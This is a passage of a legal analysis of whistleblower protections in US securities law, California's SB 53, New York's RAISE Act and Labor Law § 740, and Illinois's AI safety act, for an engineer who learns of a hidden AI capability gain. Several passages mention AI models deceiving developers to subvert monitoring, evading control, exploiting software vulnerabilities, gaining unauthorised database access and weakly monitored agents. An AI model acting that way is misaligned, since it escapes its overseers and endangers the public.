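In version 2, the audience for the false statement matters. A private developer that lies in a funding presentation may have committed securities fraud, but the same lie to a state AI regulator has a less obvious connection to investors. A missing safety report is not by itself a securities violation, though it could become evidence of one if the company had assured investors that it complied with all AI laws. The connection is easier to show when a listed company speaks publicly, because its investors can be expected to rely on what it says.

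Version 1 is weak at both private and listed companies, but the engineer should check it differently at each. At a private company, the main questions are what the company told investors when it last raised money and whether it has bought back shares since. At a listed company, the engineer should also compare its latest filings with what the new model can do, ideally with an attorney's help. If the engineer finds nothing misleading, they have no securities violation to report.

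Danger alone does not count in version 3, because securities law protects investors rather than people whom a model might harm. But developers tell investors a good deal about safety, and those statements have to be accurate. Federal prosecutors have also become more interested in how companies control their AI. Under Justice Department guidance, they should ask whether a company has assessed the risks of its AI use and what controls it has to monitor that use, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The guidance does not make a weak monitoring system illegal, but it means an internal complaint about one may raise several legal questions at once.

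None of the three protections covers a disclosure to a journalist. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors lost their jobs after speaking to a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's internal controls. They argued that Sarbanes-Oxley protected them because a newspaper article could lead to a report to Congress or a federal agency. The appeals court disagreed because Congress had listed the permitted recipients without including the press. Securities law may therefore not protect an engineer from dismissal for telling a reporter that a developer has deceived its investors, even if the engineer is right.

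## California's SB 53

Securities law helps an engineer only when the company may have misled investors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects some employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It also requires developers to report on their models, including those they use only internally, and employees can report breaches of that requirement.

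The Act does not mention research speed, so an engineer who knows of a large capability gain has to connect it to something the Act does mention.

### Who and what the Act covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to *frontier developers*, which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by building a stronger internal model on top of an older one. Many of the duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only one large frontier developer from public information, OpenAI, though there are almost certainly more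 by now.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or use of it, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
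- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### The duties that bear on a hidden gain

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Two of these concern internal use of its models. The developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

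Each company decides what to promise in its framework, but breaking those promises violates state law. This closes a gap that an expert panel identified after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the panel pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

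A hidden gain can become a violation if the developer's framework promises a response to it. Suppose the framework says that the company will reassess catastrophic risk whenever a model greatly speeds up its research. Such a promise is plausible, since Anthropic's risk reporting already has a section on automated research. A developer that made this promise, doubled its research speed and reassessed nothing would be breaking the law, while one whose framework never mentioned research speed might not be. The law therefore rewards vague frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, but this requirement does little about a framework that was vague from the start.

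Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office in writing. This duty covers only assessments the company has made, so any obligation to make one has to come from the framework. A company that assessed its new model and found no catastrophic risk could probably leave the doubling of research speed out of the summary.

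All frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A capability gain is not an incident, but deception by an internal research model might be, even if it hurts nobody.

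Finally, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not do so about its compliance with its framework. Unlike securities law, the ban applies regardless of who receives the statement, so a false summary sent to the Office of Emergency Services would breach it. But a company that falsely claimed its internal models were no stronger than its public ones would violate SB 53 only if the claim was also misleading about catastrophic risk or the framework.

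The ban does not apply to a statement the company made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception might protect a developer that repeated an old risk assessment before anyone realised the new model had made it obsolete. The developer would have more trouble relying on the exception if an engineer had already told management in writing that the assessment was out of date.

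Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce these duties, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would violate the Act, and its staff could still report it, but the Act sets no fine for this.

### Why an internal model needs no public report

SB 53's most visible requirement is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Employees are not third parties, so a company can use a model internally for a year without publishing a report on it. Giving even one customer access to use the model counts as deployment, but sharing it with an outside organisation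 mainly to develop or evaluate it does not.

Releasing the model would not necessarily reveal the gain. The report includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to publish how much the model sped up their own research.

Before September 2025, the bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments of models they used internally. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the most serious risks might appear well before release, and it quoted the expert panel's comparison with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking. But the final amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services.

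Developers may also redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The redaction clause does not mention the confidential summaries, but developers write these themselves, so they can choose how much detail to include. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

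### Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code

SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. It bars every frontier developer, large or small, from retaliating against a *covered employee* for certain disclosures, or from using a policy or contract to prevent them. The employee need not be right, but must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

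A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody yet knows how many people this includes. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a broad reading could cover anyone with information security duties, because the Labor Code's list of incidents includes unauthorised access to model weights that causes only property damage. A narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risk.

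Whether the definition covers the example engineer depends on what they are responsible for. An engineer who reviews alerts from the system that monitors AI agents is probably covered, but one who only trains models or uses them for research probably is not, even though they may be the first to notice the gain. An engineer with some safety duties would therefore benefit from keeping evidence of them.

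A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send that office their own risk summaries. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, found it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. That should rarely matter, since the federal Attorney General is a federal authority. A more practical problem is that members of Congress might not count as a federal authority.

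SB 53 also covers internal reports. It protects a covered employee who has told only a manager, while the Dodd-Frank Act would not.

Section 1107.1 forbids the developer to enter into or enforce offending contracts, whereas British whistleblowing law declares them void. The effect should be much the same, because a company that sued over a protected report would violate the section by trying to enforce the contract. The ban on enforcement should also cover confidentiality agreements that staff signed before 2026.

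Large frontier developers must provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees who use it receive monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for those accused in the report. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this could leave an employee unprotected if they make an honest but weakly supported report and are then identified. The Act does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify the reporter.

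An employee who alleges retaliation must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief if it has reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and it must consider whether refusing it would frighten other employees into silence. The order remains in force during an appeal.

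The section lets an employee who wins a case recover legal fees but does not mention back pay or damages. Luskin expects lawsuits over which other remedies are available. The Institute for Law & AI assumes the employee could recover damages, and the Act preserves remedies under other state laws.

### Employees who are not covered

An employee outside the definition has to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. It protects every employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information discloses a violation of a statute or regulation, including SB 53, and who reports it to a government agency or a suitable person inside the company. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, therefore say that all employees are protected when they report that their company has misled people about catastrophic risk.

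That is right about reporting the violation but less certain about disclosing the evidence. Subdivision (g), as reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), exempts employers' policies that keep "trade secret information" confidential, as well as actions against employees who violate that confidentiality. A company could therefore argue that section 1102.5 does not apply because it dismissed the engineer for revealing a trade secret, not for reporting a violation.

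Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2026, has no such exclusion. A company might ask a court to read one in, arguing that legislators meant the two sections to match. Other parts of SB 53 weigh against that argument. The Act directs the Attorney General to "strongly consider" trade secret risks before passing a covered employee's report to other officials, which would make little sense if covered employees could not include trade secrets in their reports. The Act also calls for courts to interpret it liberally.

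An engineer who is not covered should try to report the violation without disclosing the secret. For example, the engineer could write that "the company has never assessed the model that its researchers use every day," which identifies a possible breach of the framework without revealing how much faster the research has become. The Attorney General can then ask the company for details. If the report needs the figure to make sense, the engineer could argue that a disclosure immune under federal law does not "violate" the secret's confidentiality. This argument is plausible, but the federal immunity provision does not mention dismissal.

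Luskin notes that California's courts also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, even if they fall outside the definitions in SB 53. The engineer could argue that the state's policy favours reports like this one, and the company would answer that California deliberately excluded trade secrets from its general whistleblower law.

### A gap between state protection and federal immunity

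Suppose a covered employee tells California's Attorney General, in confidence, that an internal model poses a catastrophic danger, but does not suspect that the company has broken any law. Section 1107.1 protects the employee from retaliation, but the federal immunity does not apply because it requires a suspected violation. Together, the two statutes seem to bar the company from firing the employee for the disclosure but leave open the possibility of a trade secret claim.

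This conclusion comes from the wording alone. No court appears to have ruled on the point, and the published commentary on SB 53 has focused on who can report and what.

The employee would have decent arguments against such a claim. A lawsuit over a protected report is itself a form of retaliation, so a California court might stop it or award the employee legal fees. The employee could also attack the trade secret claim directly. For honestly acquired information, the claim depends on a duty to keep the secret, and California forbids the developer to enforce that duty against a report of this kind. A federal judge might accept that the employee had no duty left to breach, but could also reason that Congress chose the terms of the immunity and a state cannot widen them.

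In practice the gap is narrower than it looks. A large developer must comply with its own framework for managing internal-use risk, so a serious danger that it has neglected will often suggest a violation too. An engineer who reports both the danger and the suspected violation has the federal immunity as well as the state protection. The gap remains where the company has followed its framework but the engineer thinks the framework is inadequate, and at smaller frontier developers, which need no framework.

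An engineer in that position should first ask an attorney whether the danger also involves a violation. The federal immunity should cover that consultation, although section 1107.1 does not list private attorneys as recipients.

A covered employee who reports a danger that involves no violation of law is protected from retaliation at work but has no immunity from a trade secret claim. An employee who is not covered and discloses a trade secret when reporting a violation has that immunity but may lose their job.

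### What the Legislature cut

The whistleblower provisions were simpler at first. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the April 2025 bill protected every employee of a developer, not only those with safety duties. By July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it also covered contractors.

Amendments in early September then removed contractors and limited the new protection to covered employees. They also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited most types of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, and added the good-faith exception for false statements. One change since April made the final Act broader, lowering the threshold for catastrophic harm from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

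The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the changes. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details, and the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no communications with Wiener's office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had worried about insiders revealing proprietary information, and that protecting too many people would increase the number who used the protection unfairly. The sponsors had wanted to protect the public while taking the companies' trade secret concerns seriously.

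That is a reason to protect fewer disclosures to the press, but it does not explain why a contractor should be unable to warn the Attorney General in confidence. Officials would receive the same secret from a contractor as from an employee. Narrowing the list of people also did not exclude trade secrets from the reports of those who remained on it.

### The criticisms

Ganz and Koch regret the loss of protection for outside evaluators, who can test a model thoroughly and whose careers do not depend on the developer. If the developer ignores their findings, a confidentiality agreement can stop them from telling a regulator. A contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but an evaluation organisation could not.

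The Institute for Law & AI has also criticized the harm threshold, pointing out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths across separate incidents. A human-directed cyberattack would not qualify either, whatever its scale. An employee who sees a danger early may be unable to estimate how many people it could kill.

Section 1107.1 protects reports of a danger that results from a catastrophic risk, and a risk can exist before anyone is hurt. The Public Press therefore seems mistaken in reporting that SB 53 generally protects employees only after harm has happened. Most critical safety incidents do require harm, but they matter to the section mainly because they define who is a covered employee.

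No part of the Act protects a disclosure to the public, even in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI also questions what officials would do with a report, because the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that involves no violation. Ganz and Koch hope the Office of Emergency Services will set detailed requirements for companies' risk assessments, but it may lack the power, since the Act expressly requires it only to provide a way to submit the summaries.

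The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the bill. They told the Assembly committee that whistleblower laws apply to reports of illegal conduct so that everyone knows which reports qualify, whereas researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. They also wanted stronger safeguards for the summaries. Anthropic supported the bill and argued that, without such rules, competition could push developers to disclose less.

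*More on SB 53*, a newsletter article from shortly before the bill passed, predicted that the injunctions would work as a "layoff shield", because employees who expected to lose their jobs could file weak whistleblower claims and freeze the decision for months. The standard for temporary relief is low, but the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, which requires some link between a report and the dismissal. The order also cannot prevent discipline for unrelated conduct. The article warns, more convincingly, that quarterly briefings for directors create a record that plaintiffs could later use to show what the board knew, so companies may handle the reports with future lawsuits in mind.

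### The first year

The Act has been in force for less than a year, and there is little public evidence about how it works. Wiener said in February that it was too early to judge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on whistleblowers and incidents from January 2027. Ganz and Koch reported that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. They also cited a survey in which none of the frontier lab employees who responded were confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

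Federal opposition makes SB 53's future less certain. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) described a Justice Department task force targeting California's laws, among others. If a court struck down the law's transparency duties, employees would have fewer violations to report.

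California has meanwhile moved towards stricter rules. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, setting up frameworks for independent AI assessors and auditors. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. Later that month, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials for recommendations on mandatory verification of companies' filings, assessors based inside the laboratories, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents. The wider definition was meant to cover loss-of-control incidents that large developers had recently reported, which suggests that the current definition may miss them.

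*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the recommendations, which arrived in November, include transparency into automated AI research and a power to limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If the Legislature required developers to report how much AI was speeding up their research, failing to report a doubling in research speed would become a violation. An engineer could then report the violation under section 1107.1 or 1102.5 and would also gain the federal immunity. These are only proposals, however, and Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January and that an urgency clause to speed one up needs a two-thirds vote.

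### Is faster research a catastrophic risk?

The three listed types of catastrophic risk all involve something a model does in a harmful incident. Making researchers twice as productive is not one of them, so the engineer would have to argue that the speedup makes one of those incidents more likely.

One version of the argument relies on the risk from future models. The definition includes risk from the *development* of models, and faster research could soon produce a model that helps people make biological weapons or escapes control. But the danger must be foreseeable, material, specific and substantial. A forecast about a model that does not yet exist is unlikely to be specific enough, especially if the company plans to test the model before using it.

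The argument is much stronger if it concerns the present. If thousands of AI agents now do work that people used to do, fewer people may be watching what each agent does. An agent could then carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade the company's control. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that AI models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so this scenario is plausible. The argument could depend heavily on whether automated monitors that pass only a few cases to humans provide meaningful human oversight. The engineer would still need reasonable cause to believe that one incident could cause harm on the required scale.

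So the speedup can be evidence of a catastrophic risk but probably is not one by itself. Official thinking seems to support this reading, since the state's experts proposed new powers over recursive self-improvement. Ziosi and colleagues also list recursive self-improvement among the challenges California has yet to address.

### The example engineer in California

In the table, the regulator is California's Attorney General, and the engineer describes the gain without taking documents. The middle columns concern retaliation, and the last column concerns a trade secret claim.

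| | Covered employee | Other employee | Federal immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** (silence, no law broken), to a regulator | Unlikely | Unlikely | No, unless the engineer suspects a violation |
| **Version 1**, to a journalist | None | None | No |
| **Version 2** (false statement or missing report), to a regulator | Strong | Strong for the violation, doubtful for the trade secret | Yes |
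| **Version 2**, to a journalist | None | None | No |
| **Version 3** (no law broken, reasonable belief in danger), to a regulator | Good if the danger fits a listed type | None, unless the danger suggests a violation | No, unless the danger suggests a violation |
| **Version 3**, to a journalist | None | None | No |

In version 1, the engineer should compare the company's conduct with its public framework before concluding that it did nothing wrong. The engineer may know whether the company reviewed its risk assessment before its researchers began using the model daily. If the company followed the framework and sent any summary that was due, the engineer has nothing to report. California law then protects the company's silence about the gain, even though, according to the Act's findings, public trust would benefit from more information about frontier AI capabilities.

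Version 2 is the easiest for a covered employee, as long as the violation falls under SB 53. If the company lied to investors about its models without saying anything about catastrophic risk, section 1107.1(a) would not cover a report of the lie. The employee would have to rely on section 1102.5, with its trade secret exclusion, and on the securities protections.

In version 3, the engineer's protection depends largely on their job. If two colleagues saw the same monitoring system fail and had the same reasons for alarm, only the one responsible for safety incidents could report the danger under section 1107.1. The other would need to identify a suspected violation or pass the concern to the first. Telling that colleague is not clearly protected, because the internal channel in section 1107.1 is for covered employees and section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation.

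An engineer who goes to a journalist has no protection under either section, whatever the company has done. Confidential reports are unlikely to make the gain public. The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or a state agency, but the annual reports that begin in 2027 must be anonymised and must omit anything that would compromise a trade secret.

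## The New York and Illinois laws

In California, an engineer with no safety duties can be fired for warning officials about a danger that breaks no law. New York and Illinois protect that engineer through general whistleblower statutes, which cover ordinary employees and apply to dangers as well as violations. Both states have also passed close copies of SB 53, which take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress overrides them first. New York's version omits the whistleblower section, while Illinois's keeps it and adds a yearly outside audit.

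### The RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed a final version on 27 March 2026 that replaced nearly all of it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), uses California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it covers a model that staff use in a Manhattan office even if the company trained it elsewhere.

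Some of the changes from SB 53 make it slightly harder to hide a capability gain from officials. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They need the state's agreement to depart from quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, whereas in California they set their own schedule. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

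The Act's rulemaking power could be the change that matters most for capability gains. The state office that administers the Act can consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. If the office required developers to report how much AI speeds up their research, hiding a doubling in research speed would become a violation, and an engineer who reported it in confidence would gain the federal immunity. California would probably need a new statute to do the same. A developer could object that the Act's own examples of additional requirements, such as follow-up information about incidents, are much more modest. No such rule appears to exist yet. The office opened its registration portal for developers only in November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

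Commentators disagree about whether the Act reaches unreleased models. The consultancy ML Strategies (2026) wrote that it applies to models used only inside the company. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reported that the Act will not close the gap on unreleased models, and that the state's new testing centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Both are partly right. The Act imposes duties on developers for internal models, and as in California, officials receive summaries of any risk assessments of them, but the public gets no report until the company deploys the model.

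None of the ten sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) covers whistleblowers. An earlier bill would have prohibited large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation per employee, according to Whistleblower Network News. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* that New York "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely". That is true of the Act, but New York has a broad general whistleblower statute, and the Act preserves rights under existing law.

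### New York Labor Law § 740

Section 740, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects current and former employees, as well as individuals who work as independent contractors and are not employers themselves. It therefore covers a freelance evaluator who tests a model for the developer, but not an evaluation organisation. SB 53 does not cover contractors. Section 740 protects employees whatever their job duties, so the engineer does not have to work on safety.

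The employee must reasonably believe that an "activity, policy or practice" of the employer either violates a law, rule or regulation or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until January 2022, an employee had to prove an actual violation that also endangered the public, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips.

The danger does not have to be a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so an engineer could report that poorly supervised agents might disable a single hospital's computers. But the danger must be specific and must come from something the employer does. A capability gain is a fact about a model, so the engineer should report how the company uses the model.

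The New York statute protects disclosures to supervisors and public bodies. Public bodies include Congress, state legislatures, courts, the staff of legislators and courts, regulators, police and prosecutors. An engineer in New York can therefore report to a member of Congress, a disclosure that SB 53 may not protect. The New York statute does not protect disclosures to the press. It also protects an employee who objects to a dangerous practice or refuses to take part in it.

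An employee who goes to a public body must usually have first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and given the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Exceptions apply if, for instance, there is an imminent and serious danger, or the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal the evidence or already knows about the practice and will not correct it. This last exception may often fit a hidden capability gain, since managers know about the model and want to keep using it. But they may not know that the model's monitors have failed, so an engineer who reports that failure should normally tell a supervisor in writing before going to officials.

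New York's Section 740 has no rule on trade secrets, which both helps and hurts the engineer. Unlike California's general whistleblower law, it has no exclusion that lets employers act against staff who reveal trade secrets. But a company can defend itself by showing that it acted for reasons other than the protected report, so it might claim that it dismissed the engineer for taking documents. It would be harder for the company to treat the report itself as a separate offence.

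However, the section does not mention confidentiality agreements, whereas SB 53 forbids developers from enforcing them against protected reports. The engineer would have to argue that a lawsuit over the report was retaliation. The definition of retaliation gives this argument some support because it includes acts that "penalize" a current or former employee. It could also cover the cancellation of a former employee's vested equity for going to a regulator.

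An employee has two years to sue. The court can order reinstatement, lost wages and legal fees, as well as punitive damages if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton. These remedies are clearer than those in SB 53's whistleblower section, which mentions legal fees but not lost wages. An employee whose case has no basis in law or fact may have to pay the company's legal fees.

### The Attorney General's call for complaints

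On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report, adds that workers can report anonymously through a secure portal, and that the alert named no company or investigation. James cited the state's data security law, the federal hacking statute and the RAISE Act, which was not yet in force.

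The call did not change anyone's legal protection. The Attorney General's office was already a public body under section 740, and the rule about telling a supervisor first still applies to people who use the portal. The invitation is broader than the federal immunity, so an engineer who reports a danger without suspecting a violation would be doing what James asked but could still face a trade secret claim. Anonymity reduces that risk in practice, though a detailed report on a secret model might reveal who wrote it, since few people know about the model. Mondaq warned companies that any adverse action against an employee who may be considering a complaint now carries significant legal risk.

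Two months later James announced a unit for AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that the unit was still hiring lawyers in late November. No public case appears to have come from the tips so far.

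### The Illinois whistleblower provisions

Governor JB Pritzker signed Public Act 104-0538 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine says the Act's whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, while a table in the National Law Review gives a date one year later.

The whistleblower rules in section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* appear to take effect on 1 January 2027. Section 99 sets that date for the whole Act, and only the safety framework and audit requirements start later, on 1 January 2028. The ban on false statements and the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk also start in 2027. During the first year, though, employees will have fewer violations to report, because Illinois will not yet require developers to follow a framework.

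Section 20 mostly copies SB 53's protection of covered employees, including its reasonable-cause test and its ban on contracts that prevent reports. Both laws also require an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the channel in Section 20 as an advance on California's approach.

Illinois improves on California's list of recipients by including the state's emergency management agency, whose equivalent California does not list. The agency also receives developers' summaries of internal-use risk, so an official could compare an engineer's account with the company's summary and might notice that it omits the model the researchers use every day. Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline, which lets them describe a problem without handing over documents.

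The Act exempts a covered employee's report from public records requests if it is "made under Section 30", but section 30 has nothing to do with reports. The drafters almost certainly meant section 20, and a court would probably read it that way. Until one does, an engineer should mark a report as confidential to discourage its release and to help show that the disclosure was made "in confidence", as the federal immunity requires.

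Section 20 also has a weakness in that the Act does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a fine and gives individuals no right to sue. A covered employee who is fired in retaliation will therefore probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

That statute is broader. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a practice they believe in good faith is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Good faith is easier to show than reasonable cause. The retaliation section does not require the employee to tell a supervisor first and has no exclusion for trade secrets.

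The AI law also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that bars employers from punishing a worker who reveals, or threatens to reveal, "in good faith any violation" of the AI law. Unlike the main provisions around it, this sentence doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so read literally, it protects an engineer who reveals a violation to a journalist.

A good argument for the literal reading is that the Whistleblower Act already protected reports of illegal conduct to agencies and supervisors, so the new sentence would add little if it covered only reports to the same people. A company would reply that the legislature, which took such care over trade secrets in this law, would have mentioned leaks to the press if it had meant to protect them. It could also argue that "any violation" means an actual violation, because the older provisions refer to a good-faith *belief* and this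 one does not. The courts have not had to decide either point, since the sentence is not yet in force. If the engineer won on both, they would keep their job but still have no immunity from a trade secret claim.

### What an audit could reveal

From 2028, each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act's safety and transparency requirements. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

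An auditor could easily discover a hidden capability gain. To check whether the developer reviewed its models before extensive internal use, as it promised in its framework, the auditor needs to know which internal models exist, when staff began using them and what the assessments found. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

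Much less of this will reach the public. The auditor must describe material deviations from the requirements, and the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days. If the developer let its researchers use the new model for months without the promised review, the auditor should report it, but if the review was done properly, the auditor has no reason to report how much faster the research has become. The developer may redact trade secrets on the same terms as in California. A reader might learn that the developer had removed a passage about an internal model, but not what the model could do.

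Officials may not see much more. The Act gives the agency and the Attorney General access to the report "with redactions". Another section exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, but the Act does not explain how. The audit is also slow enough that a model that doubled the speed of research in January might have a successor before the next audit.

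### Whether auditors can speak

An auditor who finds something alarming has less protection than the developer's own staff. Section 20 protects covered employees, which appears to cover only the developer's employees because the section's notice rules refer to workplaces that the developer maintains. The Act also expressly lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements on auditors, restrict their note-taking and make them read documents on its premises, with no exception for warnings to officials.

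Two other laws partly fill the gap. The federal immunity covers any individual, so a member of the audit team who reported a suspected violation to the Attorney General in confidence would not be liable for disclosing a trade secret. The new sentence in the Whistleblower Act does not require the violation to be by the employee's own employer, so an audit firm could break the law by dismissing someone for revealing a client's violation. But the Act does not stop the developer from choosing a different firm the following year, and that prospect may deter disclosure more than the threat of dismissal. An auditor who sees a danger but no violation has no immunity and can only try to convey the problem in the audit report.

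### The example engineer in New York and Illinois

The table covers retaliation once both laws are in force. In the table, "regulator" means the state's Attorney General, and the engineer describes the capability gain without taking documents.

| | New York | Illinois | Difference from California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** (silence, no law broken), to a regulator | Unlikely | Unlikely | Little, unless New York makes a new reporting rule |
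| **Version 1**, to a journalist | None | None | None |
| **Version 2** (false statement or missing report), to a regulator | Strong, usually after telling a supervisor | Strong | No trade secret exclusion for employees without safety duties |
| **Version 2**, to a journalist | None | Arguable if the company broke the state's AI law | Illinois may protect the engineer |
| **Version 3** (no law broken, reasonable belief in danger), to a regulator | Good, usually after telling a supervisor | Good | Covers employees without safety duties and smaller dangers |
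| **Version 3**, to a journalist | None | None, unless the danger suggests a violation of the state's AI law | Little |

The improvement over California is largest in Version 3. If two colleagues in New York or Illinois see the same monitoring system fail, both can tell the state's Attorney General, whereas in California only the one responsible for safety incidents clearly can. Neither New York nor Illinois gives them immunity from a trade secret claim if they suspect no violation. Illinois does stop the developer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger. In New York, an employee sued over the report would have to persuade a court that the claim was retaliation.

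In version 2, New York's statute may also cover violations of other states' laws, because it refers to any "federal, state or local statute". If so, an engineer in the New York office of a Californian developer could report a breach of SB 53 without waiting for the RAISE Act to take effect. Both states' general laws also protect a report of securities fraud made only to a supervisor, which the Dodd-Frank Act does not.

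Version 1 comes out much the same in all three states, and New York's rulemaking power offers the quickest way to change that.

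## The pending US AI Whistleblower Protection Act

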